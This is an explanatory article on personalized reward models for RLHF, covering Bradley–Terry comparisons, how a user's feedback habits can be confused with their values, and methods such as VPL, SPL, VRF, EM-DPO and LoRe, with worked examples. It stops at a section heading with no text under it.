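# Personalized reward models and what repeated feedback reveals about a user's values and habits

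## What is a personalized reward model, and how does a habit differ from a value?

A reward model scores an AI's responses, and developers train it to give higher scores to the responses people prefer. Training one is the middle step of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of fitting chatbots to human judgement. People compare responses, the reward model learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot then learns to produce responses that score well. A personalized reward model uses one user's earlier feedback to predict which responses that user will prefer.

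However, feedback reflects a person's habits as well as what they want. One user gives a thumbs-up to nearly everything, while another reads the first answer carefully and only glances at the second. A user's *values* are what the user would want the system's responses to be like, regardless of how the user answers questions about them. An *expression habit* is a lasting feature of how the user turns a judgement into feedback, such as leniency, inconsistency or a tendency to choose the first option. A personalized reward model learns from a mixture of the two, and it is far from obvious that anyone can separate them.

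### From comparisons to scores

Most of the feedback behind reward models consists of pairwise comparisons, in which a person sees two responses to the same prompt and picks one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, asked contractors to compare clips of simulated robots and Atari games, each a second or two long, because in some domains people found comparing easier than giving a numerical score. Lawyers also seem to be better at comparing than scoring. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, had practising attorneys judge legal documents that a language model had deliberately written at three levels of quality. The attorneys' comparisons recovered the intended order with a mean rank correlation of 0.908, while scoring against a rubric reached 0.150 and took more than twice as long.

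The usual way to turn such choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Bradley and Terry formalized in 1952. Applied to a reward r, it reads:

P(a over b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The logistic function σ maps any number to a number between 0 and 1. Suppose response a has a reward of 2 and response b has a reward of 1. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that people pick a over b 73 times in 100. A difference of 2 gives 88 times in 100, and a difference of 0 gives 50. Training adjusts r to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible.

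The prediction depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Rewards of 12 and 11 would give the same 73 per cent, so comparisons determine rewards only up to an added constant, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*. This is harmless because nobody needs the constant. The paper also mentions a more serious restriction, which is that the model puts all options in a single order. No reward function fits someone who prefers a to b, b to c and c to a.

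### What goes wrong with one reward for everyone

Standard RLHF fits a single reward function r to everyone's choices. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which half of users want detailed answers and half want concise ones. When their choices are pooled, each kind of answer is chosen about half the time, so the fitted model rates the two kinds alike. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) uses formal and casual prose to make the same point, that the averaged reward satisfies neither user.

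An uneven split is worse for the smaller group. Suppose 70 per cent of users prefer detail and 30 per cent prefer brevity, each with a reward difference of 2. Detailed answers then win about 65 per cent of the pooled comparisons, which corresponds to a shared reward difference of 0.63 in favour of detail. This is a mild preference, but a chatbot that learns to maximize the shared reward will produce the detailed answer every time, including for the 30 per cent of users who prefer a brief one.

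A personalized reward model bases its score for each user on a per-user latent, a hidden variable inferred from that user's feedback. The reward r(a) becomes r(a, z), with a different z for each user. Poddar and colleagues infer z by variational inference, a way of approximating a probability distribution over hidden variables. They stress that this adds few data requirements. The method needs several comparisons known to come from the same person, but no demographic information.

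A latent can also be simple. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026), all users share one set of reward directions, and each user's weights on them are a population average plus a personal deviation. Setting the deviations to zero gives every user the same reward. The weights can be positive or negative, so one user can reward exactly what another penalizes.

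Models in this family improve prediction, but *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) lists what their latents represent as a question that earlier latent-user methods leave open.

### A model of how a person answers

Between what a user wants and what the user clicks lie attention, screen layout and a certain amount of carelessness. Researchers have added terms for most of these to the Bradley–Terry formula at one time or another. Set side by side, the standard parts make up a composite, in a notation of its own:

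P(choose a) = (1 − λ) σ(β[w·Δφ + h·Δψ] + c·s) + λ/2

Inside the square brackets, φ is a list of features of a response (such as length, warmth and accuracy), and Δφ is the list for a minus the list for b. The weights w are the user's values, meaning how much each feature matters to what the user wants and in which direction. The product w·Δφ multiplies each difference by its weight and adds up the results. ψ is also a list of content features, and h represents the user's habits towards them, such as a pull towards whatever looks longer or has more bullet points. The two lists can overlap. Length may well be in both, and this overlap causes most of the difficulty.

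Terms like h·Δψ have a practical precedent in Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote for the better of two models' answers. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang added differences in length and formatting to a Bradley–Terry regression over all votes. Length was the dominant style factor, and once they controlled for style, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most frontier models of the day. They chose to classify length as style, but acknowledge that what counts as a confounder is partly a matter of interpretation, since a step-by-step explanation can make an answer both longer and better.

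The term c·s represents the effect of position, where s is +1 when a comes first and −1 when a comes second, and c is positive for a user drawn to the first option. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses the same coding for 21 AI judges, building on order-effect models that go back to Davidson and Beaver (1977). Its formula for human comparisons omits the term, which makes the substantial assumption that position doesn't affect people's choices.

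β is the consistency parameter: it says how reliably the user's choices follow differences in reward. At β = 0 the bracket has no influence at all, and at a high β the user almost always picks what the bracket favours. Standard practice, according to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), is to treat β as a fixed number for all feedback. In the composite each user has one.

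The last parameter, λ, is the rate of random answers, half of which pick a by chance. Christiano and colleagues set it at 10 per cent for everyone, reasoning that people have a constant chance of error even when one option is far better. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) gives this mixture as an explicit formula and estimates the rate from data. *Users as Annotators* (2025) distinguishes attentive users from casual ones, who may label at random, which suggests a separate λ for each person. Random answers and a low β both make a user look erratic, but a low β mostly affects choices between options the user values about equally, while λ = 0.1 keeps the probability of any choice at or below 95 per cent, however large the difference between the options.

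Suppose a is somewhat better by the user's values (w·Δφ = 0.5), the user has no content habit, and β = 2, c = 0.4 and λ = 0.1. The user picks a 77 per cent of the time when it comes first and 63 per cent when it comes second. If β drops to 0.2, the effect of position stays the same because β does not scale it. The user then picks a only 43 per cent of the time when it comes second, despite still preferring it.

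Thumbs-ups and star ratings concern one response at a time, so the model compares the response's score with the user's own threshold, t, rather than with another response's score. The user gives a thumbs-up with probability (1 − λ) σ(β[w·φ + h·ψ − t]) + λ/2. A lenient user has a low t. A five-star scale needs four thresholds, one between each pair of neighbouring ratings. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) also uses a latent utility that must exceed a threshold, but with a Gaussian curve in place of σ. When a user compares two responses, t cancels because it is the same for both.

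### Two users who answer alike

In this example, length is the only feature, measured in units of 200 words. Vera wants long, thorough answers and reads them, so her w is +1 and her h is 0. Hugo would be happier with short answers, so his w is −0.5. But he skims and clicks whichever answer looks fuller, so his h is +1.5. For simplicity, both have β = 1, c = 0 and λ = 0.

When one answer is one unit longer than the other, the bracket equals 1 for both Vera and Hugo, so each picks the longer answer 73 per cent of the time. With a gap of three units, each picks it 95 per cent of the time. Their choice probabilities are the same for every pair of answers, because length enters the formula only through the sum of w and h.

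Both characters are plausible. People often favour more detailed responses, which tend to be longer, and *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) leaves open whether human preference is independent of length. As for Hugo, *ResponseRank* (2025) raises the possibility that annotators skim or skip parts of longer texts.

A reward model fitted to these choices has no basis for giving Vera and Hugo different latents, so a chatbot that follows the model will write at length for both. This serves Vera well, but Hugo's own clicks lead the chatbot to give him the opposite of what he wants. This problem is *merging*, in which habit and value enter the same latent and nobody can tell them apart.

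### Identification

More data of the same kind would not separate Hugo's values from his habits. Statisticians call a quantity *identified* if the distribution of the data fixes it uniquely, so that unlimited data of that kind would reveal it. *The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel, 2018) traces the textbook example to Philip Wright, who noticed in 1915 that what looked like an upward-sloping demand curve for pig iron was really a supply curve. Prices and quantities record only the points where supply and demand meet, so another decade of records would not separate the two curves. Vera's and Hugo's choices likewise reflect only the combined effect of value and habit, so they identify the sum w + h but not w or h separately.

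Having too little data is a separate problem. Twenty comparisons from a new user may leave w + h very uncertain, but two thousand will give a precise estimate. Manski (2022), in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory*, distinguishes sampling problems from identification problems, following Koopmans's 1949 paper that introduced the term "identification". More observations reduce sampling problems, but solving an identification problem requires stronger assumptions or a different kind of data.

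Relying on assumptions is easier but more dangerous. If we assume that h = 0 for everyone, we can identify w immediately, but we must then conclude that Hugo values long answers, even if he only chooses them out of habit. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that ordinary RLHF relies on a similar assumption, that the annotation task validly captures the annotator's preference.

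Accurate prediction does not show that a model's parameters are identified either, as *Causal inference for data centric engineering* (2022) points out. A reward model that has learned w + h predicts Hugo's next click as well as any model could, so testing it on held-out comparisons would not reveal a problem. The error appears only when the model is used for its intended purpose, deciding what to write for him.

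### A habit the user stands by

Most of the symbols are easy to classify as habit or value. Position on the screen is not a property of a response, so c cannot be part of what anyone wants responses to be like, and the same is true of β, λ and t. Classifying h is harder because, like w, it concerns content.

Suppose a friend points out to Hugo that he picks the longer answer without reading it. Hugo replies that he is busy and that longer answers usually cover more, so on reflection he plans to keep doing it. His habit may now seem to have become a value.

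But that depends on what he has endorsed. Suppose he were offered an answer half as long that covers the same ground, without having to choose between answers. If he would gladly take it, he has endorsed a shortcut for answering questions, perhaps a sensible one, and w has not changed. If he would still want the long version, he does value length, and w was wrong from the start. Approving of a habit is not enough to make it part of w. For example, a user who gives thumbs-ups generously as a matter of principle holds a value in the everyday sense, but her generosity belongs in t because it is not about what the responses should be like.

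The same trait can both distort a user's feedback and affect which answers suit them. Hugo's skimming distorts his feedback when he judges responses. But if he also skims the answers he ends up using, a long response with clear headings may suit him better than a dense short one, and a good system ought to respect that.

The test is limited because Hugo's answer to the offer is only more feedback from the same person. Yang and colleagues meet this problem with their attorneys, because each method of eliciting judgements itself defines quality, so none can serve as a neutral check on the others. The offer defines the difference between a habit and a value, but putting it to someone is not an easy way to measure that difference.

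The second weakness is more fundamental, because the user may have no settled answer for the offer to bring out. Ghafouri and colleagues cite decades of research suggesting that people often construct a preference on the spot from whatever the question makes salient. One annotator in their data scored the same neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model 87 on one occasion and 54 on another, presumably because it can seem either balanced or evasive. They acknowledge that noise models with parameters for each annotator can absorb much of this variation, but object that such models don't distinguish an answer with no opinion behind it from one that holds only under a particular framing. The composite formula has the same problem, since λ covers only the first case. It also treats w as a constant, when for a user like this annotator w is at best an average over framings.

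Their other example has the opposite problem, too much stability. Two annotators judge which response is more helpful. One takes "helpful" to mean informative, the other takes it to mean emotionally supportive, and each sticks to that reading. The first might in fact prefer warmth from a chatbot, but judge informativeness because she thinks that is what she was asked to judge. Her answers would be perfectly consistent, so no test of consistency would flag them, and a model fitted to them would put the weight on the wrong feature.

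## How does a variational reward model infer a latent for each user?

Variational Preference Learning (VPL), which Poddar and colleagues proposed in 2024, uses an encoder to map a few of one user's comparisons to a latent z. A decoder then scores new responses with a reward r(s, z), where s is a prompt together with one response. Developers train the two networks together on comparisons from many users, without having to define types of user beforehand. Inferring z for a new user takes one pass through the encoder and no further training.

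### From labelled pairs to a score

Suppose a new user has compared eight pairs of responses. A pretrained language model converts each response, along with its prompt, into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. A small network then combines the two embeddings of each pair into one vector. The chosen response always goes in first, so the order of the inputs shows which one the user preferred.

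The encoder pools the eight vectors by self-attention, which takes weighted averages of the vectors and computes the weights from the vectors themselves. The weighting helps because some comparisons are better evidence than others. If both answers in a pair are equally detailed, the user's choice reveals little about whether they prefer detailed answers, and attention can give that pair a low weight.

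The encoder uses the pooled result to produce a mean μ and a variance v for each dimension of z, which has 512 or 1,024 dimensions in the language experiments. These define a Gaussian distribution over latents, which is ideally wide when the comparisons are few or uninformative. The system draws z at random from this Gaussian, appends it to the embedding of a new response and passes both to the decoder. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025), which adapts VPL to general preference data, uses a two-layer network as the decoder. The difference between two scores, r(a, z) − r(b, z), then goes into the Bradley–Terry formula as before.

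Each training example consists of one comparison to predict and a *context*, which is a set of other comparisons by the same user. The encoder infers z from the context. With larger datasets, Poddar and colleagues found it essential to repeat each comparison with four or eight different contexts.

### The evidence lower bound

Ideally, training would maximize the probability of everyone's labels, averaged over all the values z might take. Statisticians call this quantity the evidence. With a neural network inside the average nobody can compute it exactly, so variational methods maximize something that is never larger than the evidence and that they can compute:

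log p(y) ≥ E[log p(y | z)] − KL(q(z) ‖ p(z))

y stands for the labels, q(z) is the Gaussian from the encoder, and E is an average over draws of z from q. The prior p(z) is the model's distribution over z before it has any comparisons from the user, typically a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 in every dimension. The right-hand side is the evidence lower bound.

E[log p(y | z)] measures how well the model predicts a user's choices from z. A label contributes ln 0.88, or −0.13, if the model gave the chosen response a probability of 0.88, and −2.12 if it gave that response 0.12. Raising this term means finding a z, and a way of using it, that makes users' actual choices probable.

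KL(q(z) ‖ p(z)), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the encoder's Gaussian departs from the prior. If the prior is a standard Gaussian and the encoder's Gaussian has mean μ and variance v, the divergence is ½(μ² + v − 1 − ln v) for each dimension. It is zero when μ = 0 and v = 1, but an encoder that gives this output for every user provides no information about any of them. A more specific output, such as μ = 1 and v = 0.25, gives a divergence of 0.82 in that dimension.

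The two terms trade off against each other. In the earlier population, half of users want detailed answers and half want concise ones, with a reward difference of 2 either way. Without a latent, the best prediction for every comparison is 50 per cent, which contributes −0.69 per label. A latent that reliably tells the two types apart raises the average to about −0.37, a gain of roughly 0.3 per label. The total gain exceeds the penalty of 0.82 per user once the latent helps to predict three labels.

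Developers multiply the divergence by a KL weight to adjust this balance. Papers often write this weight as β, but it is unrelated to the consistency parameter. Poddar and colleagues set it to 0.0001 for one language dataset and 0 for the other. With a weight of 0, only the prediction term is left, so nothing in the training objective ties the width of the Gaussian to how much the comparisons reveal. The width is then a doubtful measure of uncertainty.

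### What the latent can hold

The prediction term of the bound rises whenever z contains information about the user that helps predict labels, whether or not that information concerns values. The divergence term depends on how far q differs from the prior, whatever the difference represents.

A third user, Nora, wants short answers just as Hugo does (w = −0.5), but she reads both options and has no length habit. When one answer is a unit longer than the other, Nora picks the longer one 38 per cent of the time, while Vera and Hugo each pick it 73 per cent of the time. The encoder can raise the bound by placing Vera and Hugo together and Nora elsewhere, so z encodes w + h. Placing Hugo with Nora would not raise the bound, even though those two want the same thing.

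The latent can also encode how consistently a user's choices follow differences in reward. If one user is more consistent than another, the decoder can fit this by giving the first user's rewards a larger scale, and Poddar and colleagues found that rewards had very different scales for different z. VPL's decoder can't represent a habit of picking the first option, because it scores each response only from its text and z, not its position on the screen, so the habit can only appear as noise.

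*Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (2026) adapts VPL to federated learning, in which users' data stay on their own devices. Its formula adds an adjustment, computed from z, to the model's outputs for choosing A and choosing B. As written, the adjustment doesn't depend on what the responses contain, so it is the same for every pair. If A is the option on the left of the screen, the adjustment has the same form as the position term c·s. In this formula z, which the paper calls a preference vector, could represent a habit of clicking on the left but not a wish for shorter answers.

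Sometimes the data can distinguish a value from a habit, as they might distinguish a liking for length from low consistency. Even then, the bound does not favor putting the two in separate dimensions of z. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) proves more generally that no method can recover the true separate factors from observations alone without built-in assumptions about both the model and the data. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) explains that one can always construct a second model that generates exactly the same data but whose latents are scrambled versions of the first model's.

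Suppose a latent has two dimensions, the first for a user's liking for length and the second for their consistency. If the plane is rotated by 45 degrees, each dimension becomes a mix of value and habit. A standard Gaussian prior is round, so the rotation leaves it unchanged, and a decoder that rotates back before scoring gives every set of labels the same probability as before. The 2018 paper leaves open the possibility of separating the two in practice, because real data may have structure that a well-chosen assumption can exploit, but VPL makes no such assumption about habits.

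### Experiments with simulated users

Poddar and colleagues knew of no large, realistic dataset of diverse users' preferences, so they built two to test VPL on language models. For *Pets*, GPT-4 wrote 100 sentences about each of four animals, and two simulated users ranked the animals. Both put birds first and rabbits last, but they ranked dogs and cats in opposite orders. Each user's context contained one to four comparisons between a dog sentence and a cat sentence, so a single comparison was enough to identify the user.

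*UltraFeedback-P* is harder. It starts from an existing collection of responses with separate scores for helpfulness, honesty, instruction following and truthfulness. Each simulated user cares about one of these and always picks the response that scores higher on it. UF-P-2 has a helpfulness user and an honesty user, and it keeps only the pairs on which they disagree, about 4,000 of them. UF-P-4 has all four users and drops only the pairs on which everyone agrees. With GPT-2 as the base model, the percentages of choices predicted correctly were:

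| Test set | One shared reward | VPL |
|---|---|---|
| Pets, dog–cat pairs only | 63.27 | 100 |
| Pets, all pairs | 94.92 | 100 |
| UF-P-2 | 49.84 | 74.75 |
| UF-P-4 | 53.48 | 61.49 |

The shared reward scored 49.84 per cent on UF-P-2 because the two users disagree about every pair by design, so a model that gives both the same answer is right half the time. VPL's 25-point lead therefore measures how well z distinguishes two opposed users in data selected to require it, and by that standard VPL did well. Even when Poddar and colleagues trained on the honesty user alone, both VPL and the shared reward reached only about 77 per cent.

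These simulated users differ only in their ranking criterion. None was programmed to skim, click on the left or favour whichever response looks longer. A plot of the latents for UltraFeedback-P shows a separate cluster for each type of user, which is good evidence that z can encode a criterion when users differ in nothing else. Because the users had no such habits, the experiment could not have revealed whether z merges habits with criteria.

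In an experiment more relevant to habits, Poddar and colleagues flipped some of the context labels at test time, so the encoder inferred z from partly wrong answers. VPL still beat the shared reward with 25 per cent of the labels flipped, and longer contexts made it more robust. With 50 per cent flipped, the context contained no information about the user, and VPL performed only as well as the shared reward.

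In the composite formula, flipping a quarter of the labels corresponds to λ = 0.5, a user who answers at random half the time. This is a severe level of error, but random errors are the easiest kind to correct because they have no consistent direction and average out over a longer context. Hugo's errors all favour the longer answer, so more of his comparisons would only lead the encoder to group him with Vera with more confidence.

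### Choosing which questions to ask

Because the encoder outputs a distribution, a system can also look for the questions whose answers would narrow that distribution the most. Poddar and colleagues call this active learning. They sampled candidate sets of two to eight comparisons and ran the encoder on every possible pattern of answers to each set (256 patterns for a set of eight). They then kept the set with the highest mutual information between the answers and z, which is the set expected to reduce uncertainty about z the most. The search runs once, after training, and every new user gets the same questions.

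In simulated control tasks, a robot had to work out which goal a user preferred. Choosing the questions instead of asking random ones halved the number of answers it needed to reach the same performance. The reduction is larger in the paper's appendix, where about two chosen questions worked as well as eight random ones.

The method is limited as a way to learn values because it gathers information about z, whatever z encodes. For example, a choice between a long answer and a short one distinguishes Hugo from Nora very efficiently, but they differ there entirely in habit.

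### Posterior collapse

A variational model can also fail through posterior collapse, which is unrelated to users' habits. The encoder gives the same output for everyone, usually the prior itself, and the decoder predicts choices without using z, so the personalized reward model becomes a shared one. Researchers had long known of the problem in other variational models when *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kim and Kim, 2026) reported it in VPL.

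They suggest two causes. Noisy feedback on complicated texts makes it hard for the encoder to learn anything stable, so the decoder learns to do without it. And the decoder already receives the full prompt and response, from which it can predict many choices with no knowledge of the user. *Posterior Collapse and Latent Variable Non-identifiability* (2023) gives a more general account, with a proof that the posterior collapses if and only if the latent is non-identifiable in the generative model, which means that the data are equally probable whatever value the latent takes. Merging is different. Vera's and Hugo's labels do depend on z, and z distinguishes both of them from Nora, but it mixes what they want with how they answer. (The term also has a looser use. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) applies it to two robot simulations in which VPL's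 encoder began to output invalid numbers, which is a numerical breakdown.)

Kim and Kim detect collapse by counting *active units*. A dimension of z is active if the variance of its mean μ across the evaluation data exceeds 0.005. If no dimension is active, the encoder is giving everyone the same latent.

Kim and Kim tested VPL on UF-P-4 with two Llama 3 base models and three KL weights, and it had no active units in any of these settings. Its accuracy was about 57 per cent, the same as that of a single reward model shared by all users. Their own method, Swap-guided Preference Learning (SPL), kept most of its units active and reached about 62 per cent.

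Active units show that the latent varies from user to user, but this variation may not help predict their choices. On UF-P-2, about 90 per cent of VPL's units were active at the middle KL weight, yet its accuracy with the smaller base model was 62.37 per cent, compared with 62.25 per cent for the shared reward.

These scores are not comparable with those from 2024. On UF-P-4, VPL's original 61.49 per cent is close to SPL's 61.56 with the smaller Llama model, but the shared reward scored 53.48 per cent in the first paper and 57.07 in the second. On UF-P-2 the baselines differ even more, at 49.84 and 62.25. A shared reward cannot do much better than chance on users who always disagree, so Kim and Kim's version of the dataset presumably includes many pairs on which the two types agree. It is also far larger, with 55,636 training examples. The three KL weights they tried did not include 0, the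 value Poddar and colleagues used for this dataset, although the smallest, 0.0000003, is very close to it. The results show that VPL can collapse under reasonable conditions, but they do not overturn the original experiment.

### An invented user with every label reversed

SPL grew out of an experiment in which Kim and Kim swapped the chosen and rejected responses in all of a user's comparisons, then gave the result to VPL's encoder as if it came from a second user with exactly opposite preferences. The encoder's output hardly changed when VPL had collapsed, but when VPL was working, the mean of the output Gaussian went from μ to about −μ while the variance stayed almost the same.

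SPL encourages this pattern with an extra loss, which is smallest when the two means point in opposite directions and the two log-variances point in the same direction. It then passes z through a flow, a series of reversible transformations that can bend a Gaussian into a more complicated shape. The encoder also gives the flow a vector, which SPL splits into two parts by comparing it with the invented user's version. Half the difference between the two versions reverses when the labels do, and this part controls how the flow shifts z. Half their sum stays the same and controls how the flow stretches z. SPL also changes the decoder so that z rescales and shifts each response's embedding.

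It is unclear how much the mirroring loss contributes. Removing it lowered accuracy on UF-P-4 from 61.56 to 58.53 per cent with the smaller base model, but only from 62.21 to 62.08 with the larger one. The original observation also came from *Pets*. If Kim and Kim built their contexts as Poddar and colleagues did, from dog–cat comparisons only, then reversing the dog lover's labels produces the cat lover, a user already in the data. Most reversed users have no such counterpart. For example, reversing the labels of someone who prefers accurate answers produces someone who prefers false ones.

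The part of SPL's split that reverses includes some of a user's habits as well as their values, so the split doesn't separate the two. In the composite formula, reversing every label turns P into 1 − P, and the formula still holds if w, h and c all change sign while β and λ stay the same. Hugo's mirror image has w = +0.5 and h = −1.5. His length habit reverses along with his values, and a pull towards the first option would become a pull towards the second.

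Of the habits in the formula, only a user's consistency and rate of random answers stay the same after the reversal. The topics of the prompts and the lengths of the responses also stay the same, because they don't depend on which response the user chose. Kim and Kim describe the invariant part as background information, but they don't test what it contains in any of their experiments.

### How certain is the model about a user?

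*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* introduces Variational Reward Factorization (VRF), which also represents each user as a Gaussian but makes much more use of the variance. The encoder produces a separate Gaussian for each comparison and multiplies them together. The user's mean is an average of the individual means, with more weight on the more certain comparisons, and the variance is 1 / (1/v₁ + 1/v₂ + …). Three comparisons with a variance of 1.5 each give the user a variance of 0.5, while thirty give 0.05.

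VRF then measures the distance from the user's Gaussian to each of a set of shared Gaussians, eight or twelve in the main experiments. Each shared Gaussian has its own reward function, and nearer ones get more weight in the user's score. The distance depends on width as well as mean, so two users with the same mean can receive different weights if one has a wider Gaussian, which represents greater uncertainty about that user.

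According to the paper, a wide Gaussian can mean either that the user has given little feedback or that the user's preferences are diverse. In its case studies, one user has a wide distribution after only three comparisons, all of one style, and another has a wide distribution after ten comparisons spread over five styles. But the formula can reflect diversity only indirectly. The encoder computes each variance from a single comparison, so contradictions between a user's answers cannot widen the result. For example, if two comparisons have a variance of 1 each, the user's variance is 0.5 whether both means are +1 or one is +1 and the other −1.

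A second kind of uncertainty concerns a particular pair of responses. Suppose a user's weight is divided equally between two reward functions, one of which favours response a by 4 while the other favours b by 2. The average difference is 1 in favour of a, which would ordinarily mean a 73 per cent chance of choosing a. To account for the disagreement, VRF divides this average by √(1 + πV/8), where V is the variance of the two values, here 9. The prediction drops to about 62 per cent. A low β would also bring predictions closer to 50 per cent, but here the drop comes from disagreement between the reward functions, and the user may still be decisive.

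This caution often makes the predicted probabilities more accurate. On PRISM, a dataset of real people's conversations with chatbots, the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies was 0.084 for one shared reward and 0.027 for VRF. On a set of human judgements of summaries, VRF's gap was smaller than the shared reward's when each user supplied 100 training comparisons, but slightly larger (0.122 versus 0.116) when each supplied 150. On every dataset in the paper, including the two with real people, VRF predicted choices more accurately than the shared reward, and VPL predicted them less accurately.

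## How do mixture and low-rank reward models place users?

Mixture and low-rank models allow much less freedom in placing users than a variational model, which can put a user almost anywhere in a latent space with hundreds of dimensions. A mixture model assumes K types of user and estimates the probability that a given user belongs to each. A low-rank model has a few reward functions shared by all users and fits a short list of weights for each user.

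### One of K types

In *Clustering and Inference From Pairwise Comparisons*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2015) studied a mixture of Bradley–Terry models in which users of the same type share a single set of scores. Their algorithm counts how often each user chose an item, subtracts how often the user rejected it, and groups users with similar net counts. It can recover the types only up to relabelling, because the data don't determine which type is "type 1". Wu and colleagues favoured comparisons over ratings partly because some users give higher ratings than others. Comparisons remove that difference in leniency, but a user's tendency to choose longer answers still affects the counts.

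Most chatbot responses are new, so there is no fixed list of items to count. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, instead give each type of user its own language model. The paper also has a theorem on three-way choices, but its method, EM-DPO, uses ordinary pairwise comparisons. EM-DPO builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model. A response's implicit reward is higher the more training has raised its probability relative to the original model.

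EM-DPO alternates between two steps. The expectation step (E-step) keeps the K models fixed and computes how likely each user is to belong to each type:

P(type k | answers) ∝ η_k × P(answer 1 | type k) × … × P(answer m | type k)

Here η_k is the estimated share of users who belong to type k, and each user's probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. The maximization step (M-step) sets each η_k to the average probability of type k across all users. It also retrains each type's model on everyone's comparisons, giving more weight to users who are more likely to belong to that type.

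Suppose type 1 users pick the concise answer 80 per cent of the time and type 2 users pick it 30 per cent of the time. A user picks it in four of five comparisons. The probability of those choices is 0.8⁴ × 0.2 = 0.0819 for type 1 and 0.3⁴ × 0.7 = 0.0057 for type 2. If the two types are equally common, the user belongs to type 1 with probability 0.0819 / (0.0819 + 0.0057) = 0.935.

If the only other user picks the concise answer once in five, the same calculation gives that user a probability of 0.017 for type 1. The M-step then sets the share of type 1 to 0.476, the average of the two users' probabilities. It also re-estimates how often each type picks the concise answer, at 79 per cent for type 1 and 24 per cent for type 2. The next E-step uses these figures.

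The loop needs some initial difference between the types. If all K models are identical, every user gets a probability of 1/K for each type, and every model then retrains on the same weighted data. Chidambaram and colleagues start from a rough grouping by K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, and warn that the outcome is sensitive to the starting point.

Omar wants detail. If he read both answers, he would pick the concise one 30 per cent of the time, like the rest of type 2. But he skims and clicks whichever answer looks shorter, so he picks the concise one 80 per cent of the time. After he picks it in four of five comparisons, the E-step gives him a 0.935 probability of being type 1. After sixteen of twenty, the probability is above 0.9999. The M-step then uses his clicks to train the model for people who want concise answers, and the system uses that model for him.

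Chidambaram and colleagues tested EM-DPO on 1,500 simulated users from four countries, who answered questions in line with national polls. They scored each country using the fitted model that suited it best. On average across the countries, these models predicted 73.5 per cent of choices, compared with 73.0 per cent for one shared model, but they separated chosen from rejected answers by wider margins. Because the researchers matched models to countries afterwards, the scores also don't measure how many users the E-step assigned to the right type.

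Real preferences probably lie on a continuous spectrum, but a mixture model represents them with a limited number of types. The number of types needed also multiplies as traits are added. If some users want detail and others brevity, and some in each group skim, a mixture needs four types to represent them all. Adding a preference for formal or casual prose makes eight.

### Weights on shared rewards

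A low-rank model needs only one more weight per user for each new way in which users differ. Its formula is:

r_u = e·V·w_u

Each of the K columns of the matrix V turns e, the embedding of a prompt and response, into one shared score. The vector w_u contains user u's weights on those scores. Suppose K = 2, and response a scores 2 higher than response b on the first score and 1 higher on the second. For a user with weights of 0.5 and 1, the difference in reward is 0.5 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 2, so the model predicts that the user picks a over b 88 per cent of the time.

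The weights w_u combine a user's values and content habits, so Vera and Hugo get the same weights. They are different from the w in the composite formula.

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) learns V and the weights together from many users' comparisons, then freezes V. A new user then requires only K numbers, which can be estimated from a handful of comparisons. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) uses the same form in its method, PReF, but chooses each question for the individual user by picking the pair of responses whose predicted outcome is most uncertain. Fifteen such questions worked as well as more than 40 random ones.

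PReF learns its shared scores from data in which several users judge the same pair of responses. Few datasets have this overlap, so Shenfeld and colleagues mostly used language models to simulate users. They also recruited 28 volunteers, who each made 15 comparisons to set their weights and then 15 more between a GPT-4o answer and a personalized version of it. The volunteers chose the personalized version 67 per cent of the time. This is a good result with real people, but habits would raise the figure as easily as values. Someone like Hugo, who habitually clicks on the longer answer, would get longer personalized answers and then click on those too.

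*PAL* (2024) scores responses by distance instead of a weighted sum. Each user has an ideal point, which is a weighted average of a few shared prototypes, and responses score higher the closer they are to it in a learned space. This can represent a preference for a moderate amount of something. For example, a user can prefer 400 words to both 100 and 1,000, whereas a reward that is linear in length always favours one extreme. A second version makes the ideal point depend on the prompt and scores responses by a product instead of a distance. Bose and colleagues show that this version is a special case of LoRe's formula.

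It is hard to say which of these models predicts best, because two papers compared several of them on the same benchmark, PersonalLLM, and each found its own method most accurate. The benchmark simulates users who score responses by a weighted average of ten existing reward models. LoRe uses the same formula, so the test suits it. In the most diverse population, Bose and colleagues found that their method, LoRe, predicted 93.8 per cent of choices and a shared reward 86.4. But *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* reports 89.0 for LoRe, 90.4 for the shared reward and 95.3 for its own method, VRF, with PAL and PReF also below the shared reward. The set-ups must differ, since a reference model that neither paper trained further scored 77.3 in one and 58.8 in the other.

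### Why a single weight has no fixed meaning

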